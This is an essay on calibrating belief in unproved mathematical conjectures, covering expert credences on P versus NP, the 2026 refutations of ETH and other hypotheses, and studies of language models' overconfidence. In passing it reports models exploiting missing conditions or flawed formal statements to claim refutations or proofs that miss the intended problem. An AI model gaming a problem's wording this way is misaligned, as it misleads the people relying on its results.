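Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave numerical estimates in his essay "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". He put only 80% on P ≠ NP, according to Lipton (2019) in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*. In an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, Williams recalled that his first figure was about 75%, until his friend Scott Aaronson objected. Williams gave 45% to NEXP ≠ EXP, the exponential-time version of P ≠ NP, and 80% to NEXP = coNEXP, the claim that swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of any problem in NEXP gives another problem in NEXP.

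Williams's estimates are at least consistent. P = NP would imply NEXP = EXP, which would imply NEXP = coNEXP, so none of these statements can be less probable than the one before it. Williams gives them probabilities of 20%, 55% and 80%, respectively.

Williams has doubts because someone regularly finds an algorithm faster than anyone thought possible, while theorists nearly always expected the hardness results they manage to prove. After enough surprising algorithms, he said, he began to wonder what he really understood. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, called the 20% for P = NP "nearly 20% too high".

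Nobody can score either of them yet, but the possible scores show what they disagree about. Fortnow gave no exact figure, so this example uses 99.9% for near-certainty.

| Credence in P ≠ NP | Brier score if P ≠ NP | Log score if P ≠ NP | Brier score if P = NP | Log score if P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |

Reporting 99.9% confidence that P ≠ NP gives a better expected Brier score than reporting 80% if the real chance that P = NP is below about 10%. For the log score, that chance has to be below about 4%.

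### The exponential time hypothesis

In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and every clause must have at least one true entry. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. But exactly one of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables makes the clause false, so a program only needs to explore the other seven. Repeating this for every three variables takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or roughly 1.91^n. Cleverer methods lowered the base further, but the time remained exponential.

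In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong version (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where clauses have up to k entries, and says that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. This means that when clauses are long enough, exhaustive search is nearly optimal. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP.

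*Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) described SETH and especially ETH as "widely believed to hold". Princeton's course lecture *Hardness within P* (2025) taught SETH as one of several working assumptions. In *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024), Beame thought it reasonable to conjecture that the best known algorithms reflect the true difficulty of NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. But he had earlier said, in response to Gasarch's third poll, that SETH might well be false even if P ≠ NP, and suggested asking people about it. In a 2016 blog post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow wrote that nobody could be "completely confident" of SETH, though he thought a refutation unlikely in the near future. According to Williams, Impagliazzo stressed that he had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture.

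Williams thought SETH was false. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, he called this a minority opinion and joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime, which would require proving SETH and therefore P ≠ NP. Other NP-complete problems had algorithms much faster than exhaustive search, and he saw no reason why SAT should be different. He also found disbelief useful, because his failed attempts to refute SETH kept producing other theorems. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true had become almost irrelevant to him.

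Believers and sceptics could even draw opposite lessons from the same theorem. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) showed that refuting SETH would yield faster algorithms for testing a certain type of circuit. A believer could take the failure to find such algorithms as a sign that SETH is true, while a sceptic could use the theorem to decide where to start looking.

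In late October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, with a computer-checked proof. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives its running time for any fixed clause length as 2 to the power C × n × (log log n)/√(log n), for some constant C, times a polynomial in the formula's length. The fraction tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n for every positive constant c, contradicting ETH. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables. The refutation therefore does little to undermine the weaker claim that large SAT problems are hard in practice.

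Theorists adjusted quickly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) lists a paper by Pasin Manurangsi that appeared in 2017 as a result about "ETH-hardness" and has "Almost-ETH-hardness" in the title of a new version dated October 27. Fortnow points out that the many results researchers had derived from ETH and SETH have lost their support but may still be true.

The refutation of ETH also bears on P versus NP. Since P = NP implies that ETH is false, learning only that ETH is false multiplies the odds of P = NP by 1/P(ETH false | P ≠ NP). Someone who was 99% sure of P ≠ NP, and who gave ETH a 10% chance of failing in that case, should raise their credence in P = NP from 1% to about 9%. If they had given ETH a 50% chance of failing, their credence should rise only to about 2%. So anyone who was nearly certain of both P ≠ NP and ETH should have become noticeably less sure of P ≠ NP, unless the details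 of the algorithm justify a smaller change. Fortnow supplies some of those details, noting that the algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables, and that a subexponential algorithm for all of NP would need a far greater speed-up.

### Other conjectures settled in 2026

| Claim | What it says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
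| Unit distance conjecture | Among n points in the plane, barely more than n pairs can be exactly one unit apart | False (May) |
| Jacobian conjecture | A polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volume, is a nonzero constant | False in three or more dimensions (July); open in two |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False (October) |
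| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps | False (October) |
| Unique Games Conjecture | A certain approximation problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP | True (October) |
| L = BPL | Random choices add no power to computations with very little memory | True (October) |
| Riemann hypothesis | The zeta function's relevant zeros lie on one line | True (November) |

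The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* dates the first refutation, by an OpenAI model, to May. The Jacobian counterexample came from Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the post that announced it. Anyone can check it by hand. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

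- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two.

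The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were among the assumptions in the Princeton lecture. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both in one paper, starting from a proof by an Anthropic model. As with ETH, the improvement is tiny. The exponent drops from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths.

Opinion had been more divided on the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns systems of equations, each of which relates two variables so that fixing one determines the other, and how hard it is to tell systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems in which every assignment fails nearly all of them. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, found no consensus and guessed that the conjecture was false. He had good evidence, since a method called sum-of-squares had just been shown to solve all the instances that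 researchers had constructed to defeat the natural algorithms. He gave no probability, but if the conjecture is true, any credence above one half that it is false earns a Brier score worse than 0.25. In 2018, after a partial result by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, a commenter on Fortnow's post reported moving from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true".

The proof of L = BPL also settles a special case, L = RL, that Gasarch had begun to doubt in 2019. In his third poll, a third of respondents thought that randomness adds power to polynomial-time computation. He wondered whether they had noticed that work on removing randomness had slowed, and remarked that L = RL seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier and might not be true. Slow progress was a reason to expect a long wait for a proof, but it turned out to be a poor reason to doubt that L = RL.

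Most number theorists expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but J. E. Littlewood, a leading analyst, wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false.

A refuted conjecture doesn't always mean that experts were wrong. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that a result should be called a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the claim it refutes. OpenAI presented its construction of a "non-sofic" group as a counterexample to a conjecture, but Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed that all groups are sofic. The word "conjecture" in a problem's name is therefore weak evidence that experts believed the claim.

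### Confidence without proof

Barak argues that refusing to believe anything unproved is too sceptical for a science. No experiment can test whether a circuit of size 2^100 could solve every 3-SAT problem with 10,000 variables, so he recommends Occam's razor. He compares the simplest world in which the claim is true with the simplest one in which it is false, both consistent with everything known, and judges which is more contrived. Successful predictions also count in a claim's favour. For example, Uriel Feige hypothesized that no efficient algorithm can certify that random 3-SAT formulas with many clauses have no solution, and deduced from this that several approximation problems must be hard. Researchers later confirmed some of those predictions by other means.

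Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* sorts the problems in NP into two large groups and a few exceptions. Tens of thousands are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one would solve them all. Tens of thousands of others have known fast algorithms. Only a few, such as factoring, lie in between. If P = NP, the two large groups are really one, and their apparent separation needs another explanation.

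Setting the variables of a 3-SAT formula at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 87.5%. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing 88% on every satisfiable formula is NP-hard. Algorithm designers thus got exactly as far as the threshold where NP-hardness begins, which would be expected if P ≠ NP but a strange coincidence otherwise.

In his 2018 post, Fortnow replied to those who cite past surprises as a reason to doubt P ≠ NP. He accused them of cherry-picking, since most theorems turn out as expected, and compared them to someone who thinks a lottery ticket is likely to win because other tickets have won. He was also unsurprised that theorists find more algorithms than proofs of hardness, because an algorithm needs only one good idea, while a proof of hardness must rule out infinitely many algorithms. These are good points, but his claim that complexity theory had seen no major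 surprises since the early 1990s no longer holds. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes how Williams overturned a long-held assumption about how much memory algorithms need, and ETH was disproved the following year.

Simplicity can mislead too. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch discusses the habit of trusting elegant bounds. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit binary numbers in about n log n steps, a bound that looked neat enough to be optimal. In 2026 OpenAI improved it to the less tidy n(log n)^(1 − κ), where κ was 2^(−82). Others have since raised κ to about 2^(−14).

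Numerical evidence has misled people the most. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any number from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and it first fails at 906,150,257. The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar running count, which adds or subtracts 1 for numbers without repeated prime factors, and says that the total stays below the square root of the number reached. Computers had confirmed it into the billions when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, without finding a specific number at which it fails. Laplace's rule would have predicted the next case well in either sequence, but it would have been almost no help in judging whether the conjecture held for every number. Many quantities in number theory change so slowly that even a billion cases is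 a small sample.

The case for near-certainty seems strongest for P ≠ NP itself and weaker for more specific claims. Fifty years without a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT is evidence that none exists, but it is much weaker evidence against an algorithm that takes 2^(0.97n) steps for a million variables and slowly improves after that. Firm opinions on the main question can also change. In *Polls and Predictions and P=NP* (2011), Richard Lipton stood by his view of ten years earlier that P = NP, but by the end of 2017 he was having second thoughts. According to a comment on Fortnow's post, he had realized that any proof of P = NP would also have to prove strong results about the limits of circuits, and no proposed strategy showed any sign of doing that.

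### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

The outcomes of 2026 are a poor test of expert judgement, because some claims can realistically be settled in only one direction. Suppose theorists believe 100 hypotheses like SETH, and 90 of them are true. Proving any of the 90 would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do. If algorithm designers refute five of the ten false ones, the experts will have been wrong in all five settled cases, even though they were right about 90 of the 100 hypotheses.

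The bias can also run the other way, because false conjectures that are easy to refute tend to disappear before they become famous. Easily refutable conjectures that survive to become famous are therefore more likely to be true than a typical guess. The Riemann hypothesis is an example, since a computer search could have refuted it by finding one nontrivial zero off the critical line.

The cases are also correlated. One algorithm refuted both ETH and SETH, and one paper refuted both the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses. If someone had given each of the four a 95% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance of all four failing would have been about 6 in a million. But much of the confidence in all four came from a single belief, that decades of failure to improve the standard algorithms meant no real improvement existed. If that belief had a few percent chance of being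 wrong, the chance of all four failing was also a few percent. A calibration table would record four errors, but they are closer to one or two independent ones.

### Forecasting when a conjecture will be resolved

Experts have been worse at predicting when a conjecture will be resolved than at predicting whether it is true. In Gasarch's first poll on P versus NP, 17 of the 79 people who gave a date range or answered "never" expected a resolution by the end of 2019. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, named 2012, and László Lovász named 2017. Another respondent, Jeff Hirst, remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that someone would certainly solve it by 1990. Clyde Kruskal said 2036 in the first poll and kept that date in the third to avoid making a second wrong prediction.

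Across Gasarch's three polls on P vs. NP, the share of respondents expecting a resolution before 2100 went from 62% to 53% to 66%. The last rise amazed Gasarch, who saw little or no progress between the second and third polls. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson declined to name a date and was unsure even whether a resolution would take decades, centuries or millennia.

Statistical rules offer an alternative. Lipton's 2019 post, written with Ken Regan, discusses three:

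- In 2010 New Scientist studied 18 solved conjectures and gave P versus NP a 50% chance of being solved by 2024.
- Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved by 2012. Their best model gave each open one a 1% chance of falling per year, regardless of age, but they warned that the data were too few and the pace of mathematics too changeable for firm conclusions.
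- The "Doomsday" rule assumes that you encounter a problem at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts another s is t/(t + s), which has the same form as Laplace's rule.

Applied in 2010 to the following 14 years, with P versus NP dating from 1971, the rules would have scored as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a resolution by 2024 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
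| New Scientist | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Doomsday | 26% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 1% a year | 13% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In one other case, the Doomsday rule did better than the constant rate, reversing their order. Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so at the start of 2026 the Doomsday rule gave it about a 4% chance of being resolved within the year, while the constant rate gave it 1%. OpenAI proved it that October, so the Doomsday rule's log score was 3.2 and the constant rate's was 4.6.

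*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) lists Gasarch's own forecasts for the same conjecture. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and the proof came within the year. He considers that last forecast literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

The constant-rate model assumes that the effort and skill applied to conjectures stay roughly the same. At 1% a year, mathematicians would resolve fewer than one of the 84 conjectures still open in 2012 annually, a pace that looks very slow after 2026. A few respondents to the 2019 poll anticipated a faster pace. Ryan Krusinga predicted that advances in AI would resolve P versus NP sooner than people thought, and Bogdan Grechuk predicted that within 20 years mathematicians would mostly press a button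 and read the proof.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), written after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Fortnow says he has not wavered in his belief that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", though he would be happy to be wrong about either. He argues that a proof must rule out infinitely many algorithms and that no good approach exists. A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He added that proving the Kepler conjecture required ruling out every possible way of stacking spheres, and that mathematicians eventually did so with tools that did not exist when Kepler made the conjecture.

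Patrick's objection does not affect Fortnow's confidence in P ≠ NP, but it seriously weakens his forecast about a proof. The lack of a promising approach is a real obstacle, but experts have recently misjudged such obstacles. The Erdős–Turán conjecture says that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals have an infinite sum contains evenly spaced runs of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved it for runs of three in 2020. Gasarch, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), recalls thinking that people might prove it for runs of four but that anything longer was out of reach, yet OpenAI proved it for every length.

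## How well language models judge open conjectures

Mathematicians have been better at judging whether conjectures are true than at predicting when someone will settle them. Researchers have so far tested language models mostly on a version of the second task, asking a model to predict whether it will settle a conjecture itself, and the models have been far too confident. Nobody has properly measured whether models give sensible probabilities that conjectures are true, but recent counts of how many published conjectures turn out to be false give some idea of what a sensible probability would be.

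### A hundred conjectures in geometric analysis

On August 12, 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to pick problems that it rated as having at least a 50% chance of being resolved, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions of its own work. Half were to be obscure and half somewhat known in the field, which excluded famous conjectures. The model gave each problem a probability of success between 50% and 99%. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until September 1, with web access, mathematical software and other copies as reviewers. The researchers also had the solutions formalized in Lean. One model translated each Lean statement back into English, and another checked that the translation matched the original conjecture.

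Thirteen problems were excluded. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its estimates, three stated no clear claim, and two were missing a condition, and the model exploited the omission. One of those two made a claim about every value of a parameter outside a certain range. The model chose zero, for which the equation holds automatically, and so refuted the claim as worded but did not resolve the intended problem.

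Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved 9, or 10.3%. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which amounts to expecting about 54 successes.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean estimate | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

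The expected calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Answering 10.3% every time would have given about 0.09, though nobody knew the 10.3% figure in advance.

The estimates were better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

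The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. One argument solved two of the nine problems and another solved three, so the nine successes amount to about six independent ones. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems in groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The model solved only one problem in the better-known half of the list, and it had given that problem 50%, the lowest estimate allowed. The paper also doesn't record how much effort went into each problem. If the model put more effort into the problems it rated highest, that alone could have produced some of the ranking.

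Even if the ranking is accepted as it stands, it adds little to a forecast. Giving every problem the same 10.3% chance of being solved yields a Brier score of 0.093. Replacing each estimate with the share of problems the model actually solved in that estimate's band would lower the score to about 0.083. This comparison overstates the ranking's value, because it uses the outcomes to correct the estimates.

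Many of the high estimates rested on a real idea that didn't amount to a full proof. The model reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. It reduced another, which it rated at 85%, to the signs of two explicit quantities, but never determined the signs. A mathematician would call both of these progress, but the model was wrong to treat a plausible reduction as nearly a proof.

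Some of the overconfidence may come from how the list was made. Problems whose difficulty the model underestimated were more likely to get onto the list than those whose difficulty it overestimated, so its estimates would probably have been too high on average even if its errors across the whole field were balanced. The gap might shrink on problems chosen by someone else. The study also collected no estimates below 50%, so it doesn't test the model's predictions of failure, and it covers only one model in one field.

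These numbers are the model's estimates of its chance of settling each conjecture, by either proof or refutation. The model could be 85% sure of settling a conjecture while having no idea whether the conjecture was true. So the study shows that the model badly misjudged its own abilities, but it's no evidence that the model was dogmatic about geometry.

### Predicting success on other tasks

Language models show this kind of overconfidence outside research mathematics too. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models didn't usually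 make better estimates, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest.

These tasks have known answers and automatic tests, which removes most of the doubts about effort and wording in the geometry study. However, the models are older, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning for the short tasks so that a model could not solve the task before giving its advance estimate.

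In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. They chose tasks so that the model was capable of about half of them, and told it the result of each contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Even the models that became choosier kept predicting success more than half the time, despite failing half the time. Their decisions were about right given their own estimates of success, so the money they lost was due to errors in those estimates.

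On the same terms, the model in the geometry study would have had no reason to decline any of the 87 problems, since it rated them all at 50% or more. Its ratings implied an expected gain of about $20, but it would have lost $69.

Working on a task doesn't reliably correct the estimate either. In a third experiment, models repaired real software over as many as 70 steps and gave a new estimate after each one. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. This resembles what happened with the geometry problems, where partial progress made a solution seem close.

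### Solved problems that models call open

The geometry study also provides a small test of how well the model identified solved problems. Eight problems on the list already had solutions. The model had solved two while compiling the list, and mathematicians had solved the other six. The model correctly marked its own two as solved, but only one of the other six. It described the remaining five as open and estimated its chances of solving them at 50% to 65%, similar to its estimates for problems that really were open.

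*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenConjecture, a larger collection of conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, labelled 3,030 of 3,738 extracted conjectures as open. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, later rechecked 2,261 of these and rejected 337, or 15%. Some settled conjectures got past both models. When the researchers had models attempt a sample of 200, nine of the resulting proofs were of conjectures that a revision of the original paper or a later paper had already settled.

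The first filter saw only the conjecture and 20 lines of text on either side of it, so it could not take later papers into account. The solving model could search the web, and it sometimes began its answer by reporting that the conjecture had already been proved. Mistaking a proved conjecture for an open one is mostly a failure to look something up. It also does little harm to a model's credence that the conjecture is true, since at worst the model will be more hesitant than necessary.

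The opposite error, taking an open question for a settled one, is more dangerous. There doesn't seem to be a good count of how often models make it, but mistakes in the mathematical record could easily lead them into it. In August 2026 Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group, told contributors to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that models had settled many of its conjectures (Adamczewski 2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*). Within hours Antti Karttunen replied that one of the listed disproofs was "certainly false". The formal version of the conjecture had used the wrong sequence, so the model had refuted a different statement. A model trained on the uncorrected list could learn that the original conjecture is false, and cite a computer-checked proof as evidence.

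### What happens to randomly chosen conjectures

Announcements of solved problems leave out the failures, so Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from those with at least one apparently open conjecture, and then one conjecture from each paper. They gave every conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol and told it not to assume that a statement was true merely because someone had called it a conjecture. Conjectures left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the first attempt, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro with both earlier attempts.

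| Attempt | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 75 |

A fresh copy of the model that had produced each answer then reviewed that answer, and 84% of the 125 answers passed. No expert in the relevant fields checked them, and a copy of the same model may miss the same errors, so the number of correct answers is unknown.

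Many of the counterexamples were very simple. The reviewing model judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of those from the first two attempts. These included the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph consisting of one point. The people who posed the conjectures may have meant to exclude such cases without writing it down. Some answers included this caveat, with a note that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and an amendment that would save it. The reviewing model judged it plausible that a large share of the early counterexamples relied on such unstated exclusions. The six from the third attempt were mostly more substantial.

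Neither the length of a failed attempt nor the number of statements it proved helped predict whether the next model would succeed. Failed attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements and often seemed close to success, but later attempts sometimes showed that a central step in an earlier one was false. At the start, a model had also scored how tractable each conjecture looked, and these scores were slightly better predictors. They averaged 0.34 for conjectures that the solvers went on to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved, with a lot of overlap.

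*OEIS Open* avoids unchecked proofs. Its 492 conjectures are stated formally in Lean, and a model gets credit only if a checker accepts its proof of the statement or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Opus and the newer Claude Fable 5 resolved 153 between them. *OEIS Open* reports the results for the 100 most expensive of these, of which 76 were proved and 24 refuted.

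The 100 listed results are unlikely to be typical, because the list leaves out the 53 cheapest results and refutations tend to be cheap. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 each, roughly half of what the models settled were refutations. This suggests most of the 53 omitted results are refutations.

Some of the refuted conjectures had a lot of numerical support. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2018 that every whole number above 1 is a sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a particular type. The conjecture fails at 800,322,180. A criterion for prime numbers proposed in 2014 misclassifies 23,492,890,653,051.

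Other conjectures were "disproved" for worse reasons. A contributor to the OEIS mailing list found a disproof that used n = 0 against a conjecture about positive n. Adamczewski advised scepticism about anything that a model had settled for less than $5, which by the published costs would cover 68 of the 153 results. The rule helps, but it can miss errors. The mistaken disproof that Karttunen spotted appears in the paper's list at $6, although another run had produced it for under $1. Proofs can also fail to address the original conjecture. One conjecture concerned the greatest number of regions into which overlapping five-pointed stars can divide the plane. The Lean version defined the number of regions so that it could never exceed the conjectured maximum, and the resulting proof, which cost $10, contains no geometry.

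### Should a model assume that a published conjecture is true?

People usually publish a conjecture because they believe it, so a model could reasonably lean towards believing any conjecture it meets, and these studies help show how far it should lean. In the random sample, models claimed to settle 125 conjectures, and 56% of those claims were refutations. If the claims were all correct, a model that gave each of the 125 conjectures a 95% chance of being true would have a Brier score of about 0.51, twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

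But settled conjectures aren't a fair sample here either, because false ones are often easier to settle than true ones. The invented figures below show how much this matters. Each column describes 200 conjectures and comes close to the 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs that the first model actually proposed.

| | If 70% of conjectures are true | If 50% are true |
|---|---|---|
| False conjectures refuted | 48 of 60 | 48 of 100 |
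| True conjectures proved | 35 of 140 | 35 of 100 |
| True share of those settled | 42% | 42% |
| True share of those still unresolved | 90% | 56% |

In the first column, the model is very good at refuting false conjectures and poor at proving true ones. In the second, it is moderately good at both. We can't tell the two cases apart from counts of proofs and refutations, but they imply very different credences for a conjecture the model has tried and failed to prove or refute.

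The counts limit how many of the 200 conjectures can be true. If all 70 counterexamples are correct, at most 130 conjectures, or 65%, are true as worded. If only 84% of the counterexamples are correct, in line with the overall pass rate in the review, the limit rises to about 70%. If half of the correct counterexamples only exploit careless wording, up to 85% of the conjectures could be true as intended. A model that assigns 99% probability to every recently published conjecture is therefore overconfident about the conjectures as worded, and probably as intended too.

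Of the listed refutations of OEIS conjectures, 22 cost $5 or more. Karttunen rejected one of these, which leaves 21 of the 492 conjectures, or about 4%, with a refutation that passes Adamczewski's rule of thumb. If those refutations are faithful to the original conjectures, at most about 96% of the collection can be true. The share could be much lower, because some of the cheaper refutations are also good and most of the collection is unresolved.

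These rates are weak evidence about famous problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%). Many people have already worked on conjectures like these, and the ones that were easy to refute have been refuted. A conjecture in last week's paper may have been tested only by its author, and perhaps not seriously. The label "conjecture" alone therefore justifies only modest confidence that a claim is true, and a model should adjust that confidence for the claim's age, the number of people who have tried to settle it, and how easily a counterexample would have been found by now.

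### Proofs of false statements

A model that is too ready to believe what it reads may "prove" statements that are false. *BrokenMath*, a 2025 benchmark, tests for this with competition problems altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. That figure is well out of date as a measure of current ability, but the benchmark isolates a fault that ordinary tests miss. A test that contains only true theorems doesn't penalize a model for never doubting them.

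Newer models refute many of the statements they are given. They produced 70 counterexamples in the random sample, although their instructions had warned them that the statements might be false. Their written proofs still need checking. Jenne and colleagues told the first model that a claimed solution with a gap was "far worse" than admitting failure, and let it leave a conjecture unresolved without penalty. Even so, between 15% and 20% of its claimed solutions failed review by another copy of the same model.

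Research-level tests with known answers suggest that the problem is shrinking. The first batch of First Proof, released in February 2026, consisted of ten unpublished research questions. Many of the models' solutions turned out to be unsatisfying or defective, according to Boldt's *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026). Jenne and colleagues report that in the second batch, expert graders passed at least one solution to at least seven of the ten questions.

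Wrong proofs can indirectly make a model dogmatic. If a model treats its own proof of a conjecture as correct, assigning the conjecture a probability of 100% looks justified, and further evidence looks irrelevant. Its confidence should instead depend on how likely the proof is to be wrong. If 15% of the model's claimed proofs contain a serious error, a new proof should leave real doubt about the conjecture until something more reliable than the model has checked it. Checking the proof in Lean removes most of that doubt, but the formal statement may still not match the conjecture.

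### How to measure credence in truth

No published study seems to have asked language models how likely various conjectures are to be true and then scored the answers against later proofs and refutations. Researchers have polled complexity theorists in this way and routinely score models' forecasts of world events, but until recently, too few conjectures were settled each year to make scoring models on them worthwhile.

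A quick version of the experiment would use a model with no web access and training data that end before 2026. The model could answer questions about the Jacobian conjecture (false in three or more dimensions), the unit distance conjecture (false) and the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that, according to Boldt, a language model proved in July. But there are few famous conjectures, and the model will have read a lot of expert opinion about them, so the experiment would partly measure whether it can repeat that opinion.

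A better version would start from a collection like OpenConjecture, which adds new conjectures every week:

1. Draw a random sample on a fixed date, and have a specialist check that each statement says what its author meant. Without this step, a model that correctly judged the intended conjecture would lose marks because of a missing condition.
2. Ask separately for the model's credence that the statement is true, its credence that a named solver will settle it on a given budget, and whether it thinks anyone has settled it already. The answers should allow values such as 99.99%, since a scale of whole percentages would hide the extreme credences that matter most here.
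3. Put each question in several forms. One might present the claim as a conjecture, another as a bare statement, and a third might present its negation. If calling something a conjecture raises the model's credence in it and calling its negation a conjecture raises that too, the model is responding to the label.
4. Have strong solvers attack every item, and score the credences on those that they settle. Count closely related conjectures as a group.
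5. Report how the result would change if the unresolved conjectures were mostly true or mostly false, because the settled ones will be a biased sample.

A few hundred settled conjectures would be enough to catch serious overconfidence. If a calibrated model assigned a 99% probability to each of 60 independent conjectures, the chance that four or more were false would be about 0.3%. Extreme credences are harder to confirm. Even 300 correct answers with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million conjectures. But a single refutation would be very strong evidence against a model that assigned such extreme credences.

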